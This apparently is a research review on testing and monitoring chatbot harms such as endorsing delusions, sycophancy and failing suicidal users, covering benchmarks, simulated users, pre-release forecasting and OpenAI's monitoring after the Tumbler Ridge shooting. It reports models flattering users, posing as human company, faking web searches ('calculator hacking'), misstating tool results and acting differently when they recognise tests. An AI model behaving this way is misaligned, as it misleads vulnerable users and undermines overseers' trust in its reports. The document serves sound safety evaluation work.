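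The researchers searched WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, for opening messages that had led to violations. They kept 322 and had language models adapt 647 others to make violations more likely. Each model is scored on 3,147 checks across the 969 messages. Grok-4.7 violated the code in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2%, GPT-5.5 in 27.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. Grok-3, released in February 2025, had the highest rate, 67.3%. Across all 26 models, two of the most common failures were not saying they were AIs when users treated them as people, and offering themselves in place of human company. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, responded to one emotional message by presenting itself as the one person who understood the user's work. These rates, too, come from messages selected because they tend to lead to violations.

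### Delusions and suicidal thinking

The most realistic recent test of how chatbots respond to users with delusions is *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which uses 589 excerpts from real conversations with 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The researchers gave each model the conversation up to a user's message, had it write the next reply, and graded that reply for 16 kinds of behaviour.

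GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the study, showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 15.6% of cases, compared with 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or violence, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm 63.2% of the time. A model that rarely shows delusion-related behaviour may still do little to help a user in danger. Qwen3.5-9B showed such behaviour in about 13% of cases but discouraged harm only 5% of the time.

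The chatbots that these users had originally talked to, mostly GPT-4o, showed delusion-related behaviour in 86.2% of the selected replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the rate was 50.3%. They had picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so new replies would look better even from an unchanged model. Comparing newer models with the 86.2% figure therefore exaggerates their improvement. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is still much lower than 50.3%, which is the fairer comparison.

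With 350 more of the earlier messages included, the rate at which replies failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The simulated conversations above are all much shorter than that.

### The last message or the whole path

GPT-5.6 Terra's last reply in the conversation about the job offer was sensible, so a grader who saw only that reply would have passed it. Psychosis-bench, a test that Morrin and colleagues describe, instead scores every reply in a 12-turn conversation. A reply gets 0 if it brings the user back to reality, 1 if it perpetuates a delusion and 2 if it amplifies it.

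Scoring only the last reply can make the more harmful chatbot look safer. Suppose one chatbot scores 0 on its first eleven replies and 1 on the twelfth, on a scale where higher scores are worse. Another scores 2 on each reply from the third to the eleventh because it amplifies the user's delusion. It scores 0 on the rest, including the twelfth, which advises the user to see a doctor. The second chatbot has the better score on the last reply, but its total is 18, compared with 1 for the first.

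A path score depends on the rule used to combine the replies. A common rule is to fail any conversation that contains at least one bad reply. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail, so these failure rates are comparable only between conversations of the same length. Morrin and colleagues suggest also measuring how many turns pass before the first warning sign, which would show whether problems start later with a new version of a chatbot.

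Testing models on longer conversations can change which ones look safe. In the 229 longer conversations in *EUDAIMONIA*, Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still had the lowest violation rates, at 20.1% and 24.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6 failed 64.7% of checks, up from 30.8% on opening messages, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech more often. The earlier replies in these conversations came from ChatGPT, so the result does not show how the conversations would have gone if Claude had written all the replies.

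Many tests count a refusal as safe, but Morrin and colleagues cite research on psychotherapy and crisis lines suggesting that ending a conversation abruptly can leave people worse off. They do not claim this proves that any particular chatbot's refusals are harmful.

### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

A simulated user is useful only if it reacts to the chatbot roughly as a person would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real and simulated users' responses at the same point in the same conversations. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of chatbot replies that challenged their view and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

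That simulator responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When a chatbot endorsed a user's mistaken view, the simulator disputed it 58% of the time, while real users did so only 12% of the time. In a test for delusions, such a simulated user would keep interrupting the feedback loop the test is meant to reproduce, making a sycophantic chatbot look safer than it is. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted much as real users did when a chatbot challenged or endorsed their views, so Huang recommends checking each simulator separately.

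Studies of other kinds of conversation also found differences between simulated and real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave more positive feedback. More capable models did not necessarily imitate people more accurately. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they missed much of the variety in how people behave. That could matter more for interaction harms than for coding, because the people at greatest risk may behave differently from most users.

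Developers often ask experts whether simulated users seem realistic. In ImpactBench, in-house experts rated 81% of the simulated users they reviewed as somewhat or very realistic. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two raters with doctoral training in clinical psychology judged whether simulated messages expressed the intended distress and delusions. They saw each message in isolation, so they could not judge whether the user's state changed believably over time. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that even when each full conversation looks plausible, the collection can differ from real use.

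People may also be poor judges of realism. *EUDAIMONIA* showed seven annotators a real message beside one that a model had rewritten, and they identified the real one only 29% of the time. The paper concludes that the two are indistinguishable, but guessing would have given 50%, so the annotators noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. If clinicians have similar misconceptions about how people write to chatbots, a high realism rating from them is weak evidence that a simulated user is realistic.

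### Graders with the same faults, and models that recognise a test

The automated grader may share the tested model's faults. For example, a grader trained to be agreeable might not mark down agreeable replies. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Claude Opus 4.6 was both the grader and one of the models tested. It agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (88.9%). The researchers then had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same replies. The rankings hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 was stricter with every model. After adjusting for overall strictness, Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to favour its own company's models by a few percentage points at most.

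Comparing graders from different companies cannot reveal a fault they all share, and misjudging flattery may be one. Graders are weakest on this behaviour, which is among those these tests most need to detect. In a second check, human annotators agreed with each other on whether the praise was excessive in 90% of replies. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them on 70%, and the other two graders on 65%.

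In ImpactBench, the automated grader agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases. This figure is probably based on only about 36 conversations, because just four of the 18 criteria the experts assessed had several reviewers for the same conversation, with nine conversations each. On those four criteria, pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44% to 73% of the time. On one set of criteria about planning, all ten models scored exactly zero, meaning they showed the harmful behaviour in every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sensibly want to check the rubric and the grader before attributing this result to the models.

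Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. They might behave unusually well, or they might play along with what looks like an invitation to misbehave. ImpactBench removed obvious clues, such as leaked instructions, but could not determine how often the models still recognised the test.

Developers can also train a model on a public test, deliberately or not, and improve its score without making it safer. To guard against this, *EUDAIMONIA* kept its longer conversations private. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the opening messages were public, but they also did best on the private set, so their good results probably do not come from memorising the test.

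### From a precursor to a harm

Even a perfect score would describe only the chatbot's behavior, not its effects on users. *EUDAIMONIA* says it measures precursors of harm and "does not measure the harm itself", which would require observing users over time. It does not claim that a single violation hurts anyone. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues likewise call their criteria "behavioral proxies" and note that passing a test of whether a chatbot supports independence does not show that users become more independent.

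Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's early behaviour predicts its later behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user who was not instructed to cause a failure. Chatbots whose first reply violated a requirement violated the same one again in 82.4% of cases, while a violation followed in 45.9% of cases where the first reply was clean. A clean first reply is therefore only weak evidence that later replies will be clean.

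It is less certain that the behaviour causes harm. The code is based partly on research showing that flattery, agreement and personal disclosure increase liking and attachment between people. The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues is stronger evidence that a chatbot's warmth affects attachment, but not that attachment leaves users worse off.

A similar trial could check whether the tests predict harm by assigning people to chatbots with high and low scores and comparing the effects. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, and then tracking their sleep and behaviour. If the low-scoring chatbots left people more certain of false beliefs or less willing to stop, developers would have good reason to treat a low score as a warning of harm.

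## Forecasting harm rates before release

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how often it will fail in ordinary use. A test on hard prompts shows that a failure is possible, but not how often users will meet it. OpenAI's standard safety tests use real conversations that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.5 broke the rules on harassment in 17.8% of those conversations, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model. OpenAI estimated that it would do so in about 0.056% of replies in ordinary use, roughly one three-hundredth as often.

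No fixed ratio converts a model's rate of harmful replies on hard prompts into its rate in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared the two rates for several models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 produced extremist content on the hard prompts, but in ordinary use the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 2.0 for GPT-5.1.

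### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose replaying real conversations and substituting the new model's replies. OpenAI announced this method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026.

The researchers first pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut off each conversation right after the chosen message. If Nora's conversation were in the sample, it might end with her remark that her sister thinks she is reading too much into things. The earlier replies, including the table of fourteen incidents, would stay, and the new model would write the next reply.

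An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add these to their list, write instructions for an automated grader to detect each kind on it, and freeze the instructions. The forecast is the share of replies that a grader flags, so 20 flagged replies out of 200,000 would give a forecast of 10 per 100,000. After release, the same graders process real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates. If a grader became stricter in between, the model could wrongly appear worse than forecast.

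The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, and also worked out what the method would have forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely classify them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. For conventional tests, the rate was at least 98.9%.

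### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), while scores on hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses from hard prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the scores predicted no change.

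But a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it would be more useful to know how often the simulation is right when it forecasts a large change. Based on the published rates, it forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation got the direction right in 20 and the hard prompts did in 16.

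The forecast rates were also usually close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same for rare and common behaviours.

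That correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will correlate well with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model.

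A formal test gave the same result. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the number of failures that later occurred. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates were steadier.

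The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
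| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up information as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the replay. Most of the largest errors came from the replay, and without them the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

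The audit's only real success in finding new misbehaviour is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release, but the researchers ran the audit on that model only after its release.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also only partly made in advance. The researchers registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026 and revised it in April, before looking at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods. No version of the forecasts was significantly more accurate than assuming no change. The final version was significantly more accurate than the hard-prompt method (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes.

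The newer evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations reproduced its real rates with a median error of 1.2 times. This result tests the quality of the replay rather than the accuracy of forecasts for an unreleased model. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Forecasts are much less useful when nobody can check them afterwards, because that check is what distinguishes this method from an ordinary safety test.

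The same document forecast that the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would give about 40% fewer disallowed replies on mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI called a change significant if a change that large would occur by chance at most 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories at once. If ten categories were tested and none had really changed, about one would still appear significant.

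### Forecasts for dependence and delusion

The first three rows of the table are the closest to interaction harms, and the simulation did worse than the assumption of no change on all three. For emotional reliance, which covers encouraging dependence, exclusivity or manipulation, the simulation forecast a rate slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the real rate was two and a half times GPT-5.2's.

Chance might explain the errors for delusions and self-harm. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations, so a forecast of 3.1 per 100,000 is based on about six flagged replies. The emotional reliance forecast is based on about 20, too many for chance to explain a threefold error. A developer who relied on that forecast would have expected a slight decrease in this behaviour instead of the large increase that occurred.

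The 20 behaviours do not include sycophancy. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered people in ordinary chats, so replaying such chats would probably have exposed the problem, but only if a grader or the audit had checked for flattery.

### Using public conversations

Researchers outside the companies can't replay private chats, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply. The resulting rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of about eleven.

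Forecasts based on recent private conversations were more accurate than those based on WildChat, a public dataset. In the main study's comparison of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with private data and 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

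These figures are weak evidence about slow harms, because WildChat has few long conversations. About 67% of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat users had also agreed to publish their chats in exchange for free access, which someone confiding a delusion or a suicidal plan may be less likely to do. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for behaviours tied to tools and long tasks, which the older chats rarely involve. Errors may be similarly large for emotional dependence that lasts months, but the study did not test that.

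### What one replaced reply can miss

Deployment simulation replaces a single reply and grades only that reply. In Nora's case, the new model takes over after the old one has already built the table, so the grade doesn't reflect whether the new model would have done better by asking about innocent explanations in its second reply, or worse by building the table faster. The old replies may also influence the new one. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier endorsements of a delusion made further endorsements more likely, so a safer model could look worse when it continues such a conversation.

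A model can also change how many people reach a dangerous state without giving any reply that a grader would flag. Suppose that 1% of messages to the old model come from users with a firm delusion, and that the model endorses the delusion in 10% of its replies to them and never in other replies. The rate is then 100 per 100,000 replies. The new model has the same 10% rate with these users, but it responds slightly more warmly to vague suspicions. After some months, 3% of messages come from users with a firm delusion, and the real rate is 300 per 100,000. The simulation would still have forecast 100, because its conversations come from users whom the old model had influenced.

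Checking the forecast after release might reveal the error, but only if done late enough. Williams and colleagues measured the real rates for GPT-5.4 between 7 and 21 days after release, which is too soon to see a change that takes months.

Williams and colleagues say that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That is plausible because they were forecasting the share of individual replies that break a rule. Their sample already contained real conversations of many lengths, so generating one new reply to each covers both early and late turns. Simulating the user as well would introduce new errors.

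The finding probably does not carry over to slow harms, because those depend on where a conversation ends up. Most of the 20 behaviours, such as inventing a search result, can occur at any point without a build-up. A fair test would be to forecast, for example, the share of long conversations in which a user's suspicion becomes certainty, and to compare forecasts made from one new reply with forecasts made from fifty. The test would also have to run long enough after release for such conversations to happen.

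OpenAI runs a separate test of extended conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, partly because, it notes, some problems may emerge only over long exchanges. The simulated users in that test are adversarial, so its results do not predict harm rates in ordinary use. One way to combine the two methods would be to start with a random sample of real conversations and continue each with a simulated user who is not instructed to cause a failure.

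The sample also excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, conversations with attached files, and all Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history. People may well prefer Temporary Chats for their most private troubles, in which case the mental health forecasts would miss some of the most relevant conversations.

Like red-teaming scores, these forecasts cover a chatbot's replies, not their effects on users. The emotional reliance grader, for example, counts replies that encourage dependence, but a user can become dependent on a chatbot that never encourages it.

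### When a test finds no failures

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a tester checks N replies and finds nothing wrong. If each reply independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

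because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. After 100,000 clean replies, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000. A chatbot that sends a billion replies a day could then fail 30,000 times a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the tester would need 3 million clean replies.

The rule is valid only if the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the limit doubles to 6 per 100,000. The replies must also be independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same conversation. If the 100,000 replies came from 10,000 conversations, and a conversation's ten replies always failed or passed together, there would be only 10,000 independent trials, and the limit would be 30 per 100,000.

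OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

Asking each question only once can also miss failures, because replies are partly random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling and 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

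### Extrapolating from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the test itself. It estimates an *elicitation probability* p for each prompt, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt's p may be one in a million, in which case a single reply would almost never show the behaviour. Nora's whole conversation could be a prompt, and p would then be the chance that the next reply confirms the plot.

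They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as the prompt gets riskier. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of S(ψ) often falls roughly along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for the score:

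ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in n, to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then fail about one time in 60, although a test that ran 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have found no failures.

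Jones and colleagues tested this on versions of Claude, mainly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

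The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) that the method can badly underestimate the risk when real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test lacks. They used it on WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

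This is a serious problem for interaction harms, because the missing kind of prompt might be a message from someone in the first weeks of a psychotic illness. A line fitted to other users' conversations contains no information about how the model responds to that person. Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model itself so that its rare failures follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60, but neither experiment involved conversations with people.

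Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate p from fewer replies. They alter a model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, sample replies from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If the altered version is 50 times as likely as the original to write a particular flattering reply, that reply counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also worked for sycophancy, which they tested on two small models with 20 leading questions.

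The tests covered only single replies. Applying the method to longer conversations would require a simulated user, and the corrections for each reply would be multiplied together. If the altered version were twice as likely as the original to give each of 20 replies, the conversation would get a weight of about one millionth. A few conversations with larger weights could then dominate the estimate. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders lack for most commercial chatbots.

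A developer can instead test more of the conversations in which failures are likely. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of inputs caused most of the failures in the tasks they studied. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for their true share. If 1% of messages come from conversations that mention persecution, 100,000 clean replies to those messages would put an upper limit on that group's contribution of 3 failures per 10 million replies overall. The limit would not cover Nora, whose early messages about a missed meeting and a moved chair would probably not have put her in the group.

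## Monitoring by companies and audits by outsiders

After releasing a chatbot, a company can see what users actually write instead of guessing. Its systems process every message, so it can look for people in trouble while there is still time to help them. This is called post-deployment monitoring. Outsiders can't see the conversations, so they have to find harm in other ways.

### From a flagged message to a phone call

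If a ChatGPT user writes that they won't be here by the weekend, a classifier (an automated system that labels messages) can score the message for suicide risk and flag it when the score exceeds a threshold. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers among the company's detection methods, along with reasoning models, blocklists and user reports.

A flag can change a conversation before anyone reads it. ChatGPT may show the number of a local crisis line, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had begun moving some sensitive conversations to safer models. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a similar classifier for Claude that triggers a banner pointing the user to human support.

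According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained human reviewers then look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it to a more detailed investigation. Banned users can appeal, and OpenAI tries to close their other accounts. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

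Suicidal users follow a different route. OpenAI does not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. It may instead notify a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a relative or friend for the same purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

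1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Reviewers read the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. It contains no details from the chat.

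This protects users' privacy and lets them choose the contact. But it doesn't help people who have nobody to nominate, who may need it most.

In November 2025, Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, stopped offering open-ended chats to people under 18, which removes the need to decide which of their conversations are dangerous.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The post gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the people referred were dangerous. Separately, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. In its policy on such requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to release data only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving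 a danger of death or serious injury.

### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier that detects 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity) would find 135 of the 150. It would also flag about 999 of the other 99,850 users, so only 135 of its 1,134 alarms, or about 12%, would be right.

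Greater accuracy helps little unless it reduces false alarms about people who are not at risk. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would add 15 correct alarms but leave the 1,000 false ones. A company can instead raise the alarm threshold or have people check the alarms. The table compares these options for the same 100,000 users, using invented but plausible error rates.

| System | At-risk users found (of 150) | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
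| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity | 135 | 999 | 12% |
| Stricter threshold, with 60% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| First classifier, then reviewers who confirm 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones | 122 | 50 | 71% |

Human review is expensive, though it looks like the best option. With 800 million weekly users, the first classifier would raise about 9 million alarms a week. Checking them at five minutes each would take nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. A company with few reviewers has to send them only the highest-scoring cases, so it misses the same cases that the stricter threshold would miss.

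The problem gets much worse for rarer dangers. If one user in a million is planning an attack, the same classifier would find 90 of the 100 attackers among 100 million users but wrongly flag about a million other people, so only about one alarm in 11,000 would be correct.

### The cost of each error

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after the alarm. Let B be the benefit of acting when the person really is at risk, and C the cost of acting when they are not. If p is the probability that the alarm is right, acting does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

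p > C / (B + C)

For a crisis message, C is small. If the benefit of reaching someone at risk is 100 times the harm of bothering someone who isn't, the message is justified whenever p exceeds about 1%. For a police visit, C is much larger. If B is only four times C, p has to exceed 20%. An alarm with a 12% chance of being right would therefore justify the message but not the visit, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each action.

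The values of B and C are hard to agree on. Even a crisis message has some downside, as shown by the user who complained on Reddit about repeated hotline links. It may also help less than it seems to. The law professor Robin Feldman, quoted in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, points out that vulnerable users may be unable to act on an on-screen warning.

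When it became widely known that OpenAI refers users to the police, Futurism asked how the company would know where to send officers, and what would stop someone from impersonating an enemy, making threats to ChatGPT and getting the enemy's home raided. Many of its readers objected to sending armed officers, often with little training in de-escalation, into a mental health crisis. These objections are to how a company responds to an alarm, and notifying a trusted contact instead of the police avoids most of them.

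Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy, even if nobody acts on the results. To find 135 people, the system has to scan the messages of all 100,000, and reviewers may then read the private conversations of a thousand people who were never at risk. The Pulitzer Center article describes a woman called Sarah who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Automated analysis, such as Sharma and colleagues used to study Claude conversations, avoids the need for human readers, but it counts problems without helping individual users. Monitoring might also stop people from mentioning suicidal thoughts because they fear a police visit. The company then wouldn't identify them or show them the crisis line.

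### What a single message does not show

Many warning signs are weak by themselves. Suppose each of the fourteen incidents that Nora lists is 1.3 times as common in the messages of users who are developing a delusion as in those of other users. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that is the starting probability that a user is developing a delusion, one such message raises it only to 0.09%, which is too low for any sensible threshold to flag. But if the fourteen messages are independent pieces of evidence, together they multiply the odds by 1.3^14, or about 39, and raise the probability to 2.7%.

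The messages are not independent, because anyone who starts a list of grievances is likely to add to it, so the true increase would be smaller. A probability of a few percent could still justify a gentle change, such as having the chatbot ask about innocent explanations, but it would be far too low to justify a call to her sister.

A system that looks only for threats can also miss people who become violent. Health Tech World mentions a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, in which the suspect had posted hours of ChatGPT conversations that appeared to have fuelled his delusions. According to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, he believed his elderly mother was spying on him and trying to poison him, a fear he could have expressed without making a threat.

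OpenAI tries to use this kind of history through its safety summaries, the temporary notes about earlier warning signs. It reports that the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower score matters more, because a mistaken note can affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and without them. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so nothing from Nora's list would carry over.

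### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. The case concerns violence against others, and it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed. But the case is the best public record of how a monitoring system handled one dangerous person.

The main source is a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). In June 2025 the company's automated system detected the user's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", then the threshold for referring a user to the police. After the police released the user's name, OpenAI discovered that she had a second account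 and gave it to them.

Monitoring consists of detecting, judging and acting. Owen and Hayes say in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the system flagged conversations from her first account several times. OpenAI failed to detect the second account, although it had a system for recognising banned users who return. OpenAI judged that the danger in the first account's conversations fell short of the threshold and, given that judgement, acted as its rules required. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed the outcome for that account, because people had already read the conversations.

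The ban stopped her from using that account, but it also ended whatever OpenAI could learn from it. After that, the only place OpenAI might have seen her plans develop was her second account, which nobody had connected with the first.

OpenAI's changes affect all three parts. Several months before the letter, it brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases and relaxed its criteria for referring accounts to the police, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria. In the letter, the company also promises direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds for automated detection. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT will give less detail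 about past mass attacks and respond more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs.

The new criteria would have caught this account, but almost any looser rule would have too, which makes this only mild evidence that the criteria are better. The letter doesn't include the number of other banned accounts that would also qualify, and without it nobody can estimate how many harmless people the police would visit for each attacker they find. A referral also might not have prevented the attack, since the police would have received it eight months before it happened, perhaps with no crime to investigate.

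The pressure on OpenAI came mostly from outside. The German broadcaster DW reports that Canadian officials summoned the company's safety team and warned of regulation if it made no changes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province then sued in California, alleging that OpenAI had failed to warn the police about conversations it had flagged.

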